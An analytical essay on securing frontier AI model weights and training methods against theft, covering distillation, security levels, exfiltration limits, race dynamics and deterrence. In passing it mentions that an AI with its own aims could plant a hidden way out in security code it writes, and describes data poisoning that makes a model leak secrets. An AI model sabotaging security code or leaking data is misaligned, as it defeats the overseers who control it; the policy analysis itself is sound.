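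Recent defences against distillation offer a partial test of Khan's claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved to close a flaw, found in August, that exposed their models' normally hidden reasoning. Anthropic has also improved its detection and begun charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue and may not keep working. If they keep working and Khan is right, new Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. The effect may take time to appear, because Chinese developers can still train on answers they collected earlier and may turn to other companies' models.

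A follower that depends on distillation also depends on the leader's pace. Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has reportedly warned that distillation can help companies approach the frontier but not necessarily pass it, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*. If American companies slowed down, the follower would soon have less to learn from them. It could overtake them only by developing good methods of its own or obtaining theirs.

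### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights into three groups. Some, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data, improve the main training run. Others improve a model after that run, often cheaply, and the third group makes a finished model run faster or answer better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, getting methods 22 months ahead of its own would help a thief as much as seven times the chips. The leader would still be ahead if it used the same methods with more chips.

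The researchers consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. These fall into the same nine categories as the 38 attacks on weights in RAND's earlier study. The six additions are former employees, outsiders who coax people into revealing too much, three kinds of spying on conversations and screens, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

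A laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops. It can't confine a training method this way, because engineers need to discuss the method to use it, and it may exist as code on one machine, as a plan in a shared document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it.

The experts found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory cannot assume that its best ideas are too complicated to steal. The transformer, for example, the architecture behind most of today's language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation.

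Even an amateur could use several of the 44 methods, because they exploit mistakes by the laboratory or its staff, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. An AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might also show an employee secrets from a project they have no clearance for.

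The study's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are meant to counter the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the knowledge they need.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
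| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; a programme to detect insider threats |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; review of publications; protection against eavesdropping |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments; no remote work on insights; government-style vetting |

Each insight security level (ISL) supplements the protections for weights. A laboratory may choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Dean's forecast also had security for secrets lagging behind security for weights.

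The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels and the danger from insiders. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states, perhaps because they have seen attacks that never became public.

### Staff moves and publication

Much of this knowledge leaves a laboratory legally. A researcher who joins a competitor still remembers which experiments failed and which ideas looked promising, even if the laboratory recovers laptops and documents and a confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing specific secrets. It is also hard to separate a former employer's secrets from ordinary professional skill. Laboratories can limit what any one person takes with them by compartmentalizing information. The experts rated former employees as a feasible source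 for every class of attacker, from amateurs up.

Researchers who return to China take the same kind of experience with them. A laboratory could reduce this risk by refusing to hire Chinese researchers, but it would lose many of the best people in the field and leave more of them free to work for its rivals.

Publication spreads methods even more widely. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every frontier laboratory has built on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also became public that year, so no one could have exclusive use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone who had obtained the core of that method beforehand could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

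A product can reveal that an idea works even if the company keeps its methods secret. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know the approach is worth trying and can begin to work out how to copy it. Information also flows in both directions, since DeepSeek published technical reports on V3 and R1 that American laboratories could learn from.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a laboratory should keep secret. Publishing a method lets other researchers test it and apply it to useful ends such as medicine. The case for secrecy is stronger for techniques that would let a small group cheaply make a freely available model much more dangerous.

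### What each route gives a follower

Distillation mostly gives a follower present ability, as stolen weights do, although the practice tasks and grading also help with later models.

| Route | Present ability | Means to improve | Measures that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Everything one model can do | Considerable if the model can do AI research | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data, fewer people with access |
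| Distillation | Selected skills of a model the follower can question | Some | Customer checks, detection of coordinated accounts, hidden reasoning |
| Stolen insights | None by themselves | Large, and lasting for several generations of models | Compartments, staff vetting, protected conversations and devices |
| Staff moves | None by themselves | Large, including experience that nobody wrote down | Compartments, exit procedures, confidentiality agreements |
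| Publication of methods | None by themselves | Large, but available to everyone | Review before publication |

Some measures against distillation also affect honest customers. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Protecting the weights still matters when the other routes are open, because none of them gives a rival a whole unreleased model. Suppose a leader would be twelve months ahead of a rival that copied nothing, six months ahead of one that distilled its models, and one and a half months ahead of one that could steal each new model. These figures are invented, though the first two are close to the upper end of Khan's estimate. Securing the weights alone raises the lead from one and a half months to six. Stopping distillation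 alone leaves it at one and a half, because the rival can still steal the models. Once the weights are secure, stopping distillation adds another six months.

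## What protection against states requires, and what it costs in speed

Securing the weights against a leading state means reaching SL5, and in 2024 RAND thought no company could yet do so. The fullest public plan for reaching it is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). The task force that Thiergart co-leads produced the draft with contributions from security staff at frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators.

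### What the draft standard asks for

The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A laboratory can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly rebuild a data centre or add a feature to a chip after the design is finished. Arnold (2025) similarly argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months.

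| Group of controls | Main requirements | Why they take time |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | A network with no outside connection, and stricter isolation within it for the weights | The company has to reorganise how it trains and runs models |
| Buildings | Sealed rooms that block sound and radio signals, with interlocking doors, alarms and no wireless devices | Construction |
| Hardware | Chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them | Chip makers must include the features before manufacture |
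| Staff | Five grades of vetting and monitoring, and at least two authorised people present in secure areas | Background checks are slow, and some may need new laws |
| Supply chain | Checks on every supplier, inspection of parts, and screening of all outside data | Suppliers have suppliers of their own, and nobody has a reliable way to screen the data |

The main intended user is a laboratory close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory's best model to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the model could exist before the protection is ready.

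The task force acknowledges weak points in its draft. A private employer can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and state laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors them. The draft requires companies to hold new data in a separate area and screen it, but current methods for detecting corrupted outside data don't stop sophisticated attackers. A laboratory could therefore meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to sabotage. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force is unsure how much assurance that gives.

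### Isolated networks and confidential computing

Under the draft, researchers and less sensitive models share a large network with no connection to the outside world. The network can link several offices and data centres over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The most important weights stay in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Only tested and approved code runs in them, and nobody can write and test new code there. AI systems run research experiments outside the enclaves. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead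 swap updates once a day by drive.

In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep running its models at SL5 at all. The draft allows laboratories to run them for internal use, but the network has no public part, so a company could not serve customers from it. Anthropic sells Fable 5, which has the same weights as its restricted model Mythos 5. To protect those weights at SL5, Anthropic would have to stop selling Fable 5 in its present form.

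Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. A laboratory can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the host computer can usually read them then. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the host cannot read. Before it receives the data, the chip also proves that it is genuine and is running approved software. In 2024, RAND listed confidential computing among seven measures that laboratories could adopt within a year, and found none of them in wide use.

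Today's chips provide only part of the protection needed. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's main processor for some protection, and commercial designs don't claim to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the main processor. But a laboratory that wants such features in its own chips has to persuade the manufacturer years in advance.

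### Limits on outgoing data

The enclaves also have a hardware limit on how much data can leave, which works even if nobody notices the thief. Dean assumes that the leading model will take up 10 terabytes in April 2027. To copy that file (80 trillion bits) in two months (about 5.3 million seconds), a thief would need only about 15 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. If the laboratory holds all outgoing traffic below that rate, the theft takes longer than two months, however skilled the thief is.

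| Size of the file | Rate needed to copy it in two months | Time to copy it at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | 15 megabits per second | 2.5 years |
| 5 terabytes | 7.6 megabits per second | 15 months |
| 1.56 terabytes (Kimi K3) | 2.4 megabits per second | Nearly 5 months |
| 0.1 terabytes | 0.15 megabits per second | 9 days |

This protection weakens as models get smaller. Dean expects the leading model to shrink to 5 terabytes by December 2027 as algorithms improve, which would halve the rate a thief needs. A limit that protects a very large model for years would protect a dangerous small one for little more than a week.

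The limit also applies to the model's legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues assume that this output is much smaller than the model, and say that a laboratory needs other controls if it isn't. The assumption is safe for a few hundred researchers reading text. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second is about 31,000 tokens per second.

It is less safe for automated research. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with 250,000 copies of a research model at work. If each wrote ten tokens per second, a rate chosen for illustration, they would produce 80 megabits per second, which over two months is more than five times the size of a 10-terabyte model. Nearly all of this text would have to stay inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, summarising results, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. As research becomes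 more automated, a laboratory may have more output to send out while the file it has to protect gets smaller.

A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason for the guards and the two-person rule. The limit also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights.

### How much it would slow research

Rosen, the former White House official who rated OpenAI and Anthropic slightly below SL3, says the companies would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. Gupta reports that these steps could slow model development. According to udn, Rosen also says they would make the companies less competitive and carry a real economic cost.

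The slowdown would come from many small obstacles. Researchers would wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. They would see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They might also lose access to the newest AI models, which would matter more as those models became better at research. If a typical experiment takes five working days from idea to result, an extra half-day waiting for approvals would cause roughly the 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner was willing to accept.

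Safety research could suffer more than other research. Much of it involves testing whether the most capable model available misbehaves or can evade the systems that monitor it. This work needs wide access to the model the laboratory most wants to protect. Studying a model's inner workings can also produce a lot of data that reveals something about the weights. The draft allows this work inside the enclaves, but researchers who can't write and run code there would have to submit each new idea for testing and approval first. A laboratory could reduce the delay by giving safety researchers priority in the queue.

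Thiergart wants laboratories to reach SL5 but agrees that copying government practice would be too burdensome. She said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of American secret programmes would be prohibitive for AI companies, that security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

Labs seem able to work under milder restrictions. Babel's *FT*, which relays the Financial Times's July 2025 report on OpenAI's security, describes a policy called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it with them in a shared office. OpenAI still finished the model, although nobody can tell whether the policy delayed it.

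Money may be less of an obstacle than time. The secure data centres in Nevo's plan would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the strongest states, so even a company with enough money would have to wait for one to be built.

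### The delays of 2026

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on its model Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. The pause shows that OpenAI would interrupt some work on its most important model for the sake of security, but not how much protection against theft slows development, because controls on a skilled hacking model also have to stop the model from attacking other people's systems.

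Anthropic's delay is better evidence. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment as the two main reasons. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

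UA.News reports that Anthropic used the time to move the training of sensitive models to isolated groups of computers, fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and start gradually replacing outside software with its own. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, monitoring and similar teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them. One drawback of replacing outside software is that a new program has had far fewer users to find its flaws than a popular one.

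ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. If Anthropic had made no progress during the six-week delay, it would have lost about a fifth of a lead that long, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The real loss should be smaller, since Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time.

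Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it decides when its security is good enough. The critic still believes the company postponed something. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in a document where false statements carry legal risk, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Meanwhile, it released products as usual, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

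The six-week delay shows only what one company gave up, at one stage of its work, for an improvement of unknown size. Anthropic hasn't claimed that the security work will bring it to SL4, let alone SL5. Some of the six weeks went to alignment, so security alone may have taken less time. However, daily restrictions keep slowing people down after the upgrade is complete. A lasting 10 per cent slowdown would add up to 2.4 months over two years, compared with about 1.4 months for the delay. The effect of the staff transfers is even harder to express in months, because nobody outside the company knows what those engineers would otherwise have achieved.

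### Why one company cannot solve it alone

Nevo points out that a company pays for security but gets only part of the benefit. This matters most when several laboratories have similar models, because a thief who finds one laboratory well protected can steal from another.

Suppose, using invented figures, that three laboratories have equally good models and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing its weights to a foreign state within a year.

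| Laboratories that cut their own risk to 10 per cent | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 88 per cent |
| One | 78 per cent |
| Two | 60 per cent |
| All three | 27 per cent |

The first company to tighten its security accepts the full slowdown but reduces the country's risk by only ten percentage points, and the last reduces it by more than 32. Meanwhile, companies that haven't tightened security can overtake those that have, and the best model may then belong to the laboratory with the worst security. Real thieves would make this worse by focusing on the weakest laboratory.

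Common rules would remove much of the disadvantage, since every American competitor would face the same burden. Amodei wants legislation because he doubts that every company will adopt voluntary measures. UA.News reports that his proposals include risk assessments before each training run and independent assessors inside the companies to check whether staff follow the security rules. Without such checks, a company could gain an advantage over honest competitors by falsely claiming to follow the rules.

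Government help would reduce the burden of security on laboratories. Nevo wants agencies to share the technology they use to protect equipment from tampering, and to help screen staff, as nuclear regulation already provides for. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to laboratories that reach a given security level. A government could provide some of this help without slowing research, but companies would become more dependent on the government.

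AI systems could also do some of the security work. OpenAI already uses AI in its defences, Newsit reports. AI can review code and look for flaws far faster than people, which should make it easier to replace risky software. It can't help nearly as much with construction or with changing finished chips. Laboratories would also have to trust the systems doing the work. Dean points out that an AI with its own aims could hide a way out in security code it was asked to write, and that it might be writing most of that code by the time it was much better than people at hacking.

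### Whether a laboratory could add protection late

If strong security is so expensive, a company might prefer to wait until it has a model that needs it. Estimates of how long the upgrade would take depend heavily on what the company has already prepared.

| Source | Starting point | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Buildings, chips and staff programmes already in place | Up to 6 months to switch to SL5 |
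| Dean | Level 3, with top-priority government support and AI that hacks better than people | About 12 months to reach level 5 |
| Nevo | The position in 2025, with a national programme | 2 to 3 years to develop the option |

The five years that Ladish mentioned for SL5 research alone is longer than all of these.

Dean's estimate of 12 months is a judgement. Respondents to his smaller poll gave only a one in three chance of an urgent rise to SL5 within six months of a discovered theft, and he chose twice that time. In the larger poll, 15 of 27 people disagreed that even a top-priority government effort could reach SL5 in under six months, while six were neutral. That is evidence against reaching SL5 so quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether a year would be enough. It also doesn't contradict the task force's six-month figure, which assumes years of preparation.

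Even 12 months may be too long. In *AI 2027*, the American effort that follows the Chinese theft reaches level 5 in December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives, so it protects none of the models that led up to superintelligence. If progress were five times slower, which *AI 2027* calls plausible, the same effort would finish years before superintelligence and protect most of those models.

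A laboratory can add some protections quickly. Within days, it can cut the number of people with access. It can also limit outgoing data once it has the equipment and has moved data-heavy work inside the boundary. These steps would make remote theft much harder, but the laboratory would still be exposed to tampered chips, spies already on the staff and eavesdropping on unshielded rooms.

The slow parts therefore have to come first, as in Nevo's plan to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Switching to those tools would still take up to six months, and a thief could copy the model during that time, while the old protections were still in place. To avoid this gap, a company would have to tighten its security before it knew whether the next model was worth stealing, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining.

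## Whether stronger security steadies the race or sharpens it

Strong security slows a laboratory down and changes how rivals behave. A country that cannot steal the leader's model has more to fear from coming second, so it may hurry. The leader also has more to gain from coming first. Protecting the model's weights could therefore make the race more dangerous, though it could also give the leader enough time to be careful.

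### How secure weights raise the stakes

*Peter Jordan's quick takes* compares two extremes. If nobody could steal a trained model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. If anybody could steal one, the builder would pay for something everyone got, so only a group willing to fund AGI as philanthropy would build it. The real world lies in between, and Jordan tentatively concludes that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

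A simple example with invented payoffs shows how much the risk of theft reduces the gain from winning. Two states race to build a decisive system. If the loser doesn't steal the winner's model, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. With probability *p*, the loser steals it, and each gets 4. The winner's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* and the loser's is 4*p*, so the gain from winning is 10(1 − *p*).

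| Chance of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 20 per cent | 8.8 | 0.8 | 8 |

The more a state gains from winning, the more it will sacrifice to come first. Suppose that skipping some safety tests would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that it counts the added danger as a loss of 0.5. If theft is easy, the extra chance of winning is worth only 0.2 to the state, which is less than the loss, so it runs the tests. With good security, the same extra chance is worth 0.8, so the state skips them.

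The model rests on the assumption that theft makes the two sides equal. But if compute matters as much as Heim argues, the side with more chips stays ahead even after a theft. If the winner then gets 6 and the loser 2, the gain from winning rises only from 5.2 to 8.8 as security improves, and the state skips the tests at either level of security. Security therefore affects the race less when chips give the winner a large advantage.

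The size of the prize is also uncertain. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers both the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government and the possibility that competitors soon catch up and not much happens. In the second case, coming first is worth far less than 10, however secure the model is.

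In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat theft as one reason not to race. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a rival can keep up by stealing the leader's model. With these changes, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival does not race.

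Better security would weaken that last step and could make racing the better choice again. But they warn that only the order of the numbers means much. Theft is also just one of their reasons for the cut, along with the chance that a rival sabotages the leader or that the leader loses control of its own AI.

The argument that stronger security sharpens the race applies more to governments than to companies. Companies compete for customers and investors, and a company loses few of them when a foreign intelligence service secretly copies its model. American companies have competed hard even though the strongest states could probably have stolen their weights, so easy theft has not been enough to ease that competition.

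### Why a secure leader may slow down

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Hadshar and Davidson helped to write, reaches the opposite conclusion about security. It argues that better security increases the United States' effective lead, because planners don't have to discount the lead as much for the risk of theft, and that a larger lead gives the country less reason to race.

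Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a theft would cut that lead to one and a half months. Its expected lead is 2.4 months if the chance of theft is 80 per cent, and 5.1 months if the chance is 20 per cent. A leader that wanted four months for safety tests could expect to finish them while still ahead only at the lower risk of theft.

Cutting the chance of theft therefore gives the leader more to gain from winning and more time to spare. The follower gets no extra time and faces a worse outcome if it loses. If the lead is only a month, security adds very little time for anyone but still raises the stakes. Better security is thus most likely to calm a race that has a clear leader and to sharpen one between equals.

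A leader also needs security if it wants to pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on halting dangerous AI development, suggests that with a large enough lead the United States could pause alone, which would give it time to negotiate and show other countries that it took the danger seriously. If the US lead were small or nonexistent, China would have to pause too. A theft during a pause would be especially damaging because the thief could catch up while the leader was paused.

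An agreement to halt development is also easier to enforce if few copies of the best models exist. The agenda raises but does not answer the question of how far advanced AI could spread before a halt became impossible. Inspectors can find a large data centre because it contains so many chips. A stolen model that ran on 16 chips, as Kimi K3 can, would be much harder to find. If a little extra training could make such a model more dangerous, inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of computers.

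Easy theft also keeps rivals close together, which gives each of them a reason to cut corners. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the theft in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, where the stolen model sets off a sprint to copy and scale the system. Theft also features in simulated races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all its games, and that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. The games show what players expect states to attempt, but they don't measure how often real attempts would succeed.

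The timing of security also matters. Greenblatt expects laboratories to become very hard to steal from by the time they have very superhuman AI. If governments expect this too, they already know that the final stage of the race will have high stakes. Weak security before then would not remove those stakes, and rivals would enter the final stage closer together. This favours securing the models early, but a rival that sees security improving also has a reason to steal while it still can.

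### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower that can neither catch up nor steal the leader's model might try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat to create stability. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

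Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the reasoning into four steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States do that.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. Both countries therefore hold back, and neither attacks.

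The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing the weights arguably belongs among these attacks, since it also narrows the gap between states. But theft narrows the gap by giving the thief an advanced system, whereas sabotage leaves fewer such systems in the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to protect their weights from terrorists and untrustworthy insiders. They consider security against superpowers implausible and think attempting it would raise the risk of escalation. Their goal is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, close to where the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the same requirement, that security must stop non-state attackers but still let rival states watch and sabotage the project.

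Keeping a laboratory in that position will be hard. AI is making skilled hacking cheaper, so a weakness that lets China in may soon let a criminal gang in too. Some governments, such as North Korea's, are also among those that people most want to keep from getting the models. And a state with enough access to sabotage a model can often copy it, so a laboratory open to sabotage is probably open to theft.

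A laboratory could protect its weights very well and still be vulnerable to physical attack, since a large data centre is hard to hide or bury. That would leave rivals with only the most dangerous threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a decisive system might fire on a data centre and start a nuclear war.

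Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI lacks four of them and may lack the other three. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM does not need all of these conditions, because states would disrupt a project before it succeeded rather than retaliate after an attack.

| Condition | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's view |
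|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because AI advances gradually | Fully automated AI research could be one, and some ambiguity can help |
| A visible threat | Missing, because states may hide projects or spread them out | States can spy on projects now and could add inspections |
| A known attacker | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods | Unnecessary, since the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
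| Weapons that survive a first strike | Uncertain | Unnecessary, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| A response that reliably works | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild or move a project | Large AI projects are currently easy to disrupt |
| Firm control of the weapon | Uncertain, because AI might escape control | This danger gives even allies a reason to object to a project |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Missing so far | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the stakes |

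Hendrycks and Khoja are persuasive about retaliation and attribution, but less so in answering an objection from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage may give it no reason to stop. A state with a 10 per cent chance of finishing its project would still prefer that chance to none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would force the state to spend heavily on defences and could push it towards less risky methods. That may be true, but then MAIM would only slow a determined state.

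The threat itself may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also argues that MAIM's uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

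Security conflicts with deterrence most directly when it hides a laboratory's progress from rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. If a laboratory is well protected, a rival could mistake an ordinary model for an attempt at dominance, or notice a real attempt too late. How long rivals would have to react is also disputed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while most projections give months or years.

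Inspections could reduce this conflict. A laboratory could let inspectors confirm where its chips are and what they are used for, without letting anyone copy the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja favour such checks and see deterrence as a way to push states into accepting them. States that agreed to inspections would depend less on spies, and a laboratory could improve its security without alarming them as much. Until then, laboratories that followed MAIM would leave their most valuable models open to the states most likely to steal them.

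### One Western project or several

The number of laboratories also affects theft and the race. If three projects each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A single merged project with the same protection would have a 20 per cent chance.

However, the merged project would be a more valuable target, because it could pool the chips of all three and would probably have a better model. If that model were worth twice as much to a thief, the expected loss from theft would match that of three separate projects once the merged project's yearly risk reached about 24 per cent. The three risks are also not really independent. If the laboratories shared a supplier with a serious flaw, a thief might steal from all three, and merging them would help less than calculated.

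A national project could also grow, and Forethought notes that a very large project might offer attackers more ways in than several small ones. Suppose three laboratories with 100 employees each merged and expanded to 1,000. If each employee had Dean's 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of having at least one would rise from 78 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But a project close to the government would probably get better security. Forethought expects merging to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

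One objection is that the projects should be compared at the same capability, not on the same date, when the merged one has a better model. A model that can automate research is about as tempting to steal whether one company or a national project built it. If the national project protects it better, merging makes theft less likely at that capability. How pooling chips affects when such a model arrives is a separate question.

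This is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle the question. China might try harder to steal the same model from a national project, because creating one would show how important the American government thought AI was. Secure buildings and chips also take years to prepare, so a project that reached a dangerous capability a year earlier would have a year less to prepare them. But bureaucracy might also slow the project down, or its leaders might stop to investigate a warning sign, which competing companies might be afraid to do.

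The effect on the race is just as uncertain. The project would end the race between American companies, but teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without merging them. Pooling chips might lengthen the lead over China, but China might respond by merging its own companies. Even with a longer lead, a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers an alternative where the government helps to secure the companies but leaves them in charge. This might alarm China less, but according to the paper it probably would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

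### What rivals check in each other

Competing laboratories have the expertise to spot problems in each other's systems and a reason to expose them. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and they sell good models to the public because somebody else will if they don't. A single project would remove all of this, and its leaders would find it easier to keep the best model to themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider that situation the most favourable to a coup.

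A single project could have rules to make up for the lost competition, such as outside oversight and limits on how it earns or spends money. Forethought doubts that these would be as reliable as competition, because a government can change a rule, while a company has to serve its customers to survive. Forethought finds the overall effect of merging very unclear, but its best guess is that it would be harmful because it concentrates power.

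In an intermediate design, a single project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the leading company might have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of its best model. Either arrangement would keep more organisations involved, but each recipient would be another place to steal from. If three companies each had a 20 per cent risk of theft, the chance of losing the shared model would be back at 49 per cent, although the best model could stay in one place.

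Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) extends the question to a project shared by several countries. More governments could then watch the project's leaders, but spies would have more people to recruit if each member sent staff.

Better protection for separate laboratories seems preferable to merging them, provided it is feasible. If common rules cut each laboratory's yearly risk of theft to about 7 per cent, the three together would be as safe as a single project with a 20 per cent risk, and they could still act as checks on one another. The case for merging is stronger if only a national project can get adequate protection in time, because three laboratories that a state can steal from at will do not preserve much of a lead.

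### Who ends up holding the model

Theft, like publication, can put a model beyond its developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen closed weights would carry risks similar to those of open weights, but perhaps without any of the mitigations. A developer can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if it is too dangerous, whereas a thief may take an unreleased model that has had no safety training.

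One outcome in the table below can also lead to another. A gang might sell its copy to a government or publish it, and even a well-protected laboratory might eventually lose its weights.

| Outcome | Who holds the model | Likely effect on the race | Who can check the holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals it | The developer and one more government, perhaps with allies | The rival catches up, and the leader may hurry | The two states can limit each other abroad, but their citizens gain no new check |
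| Criminals steal it | The developer, the gang and any buyers | Small, unless a government with many chips buys it | Police, if they can find the copies |
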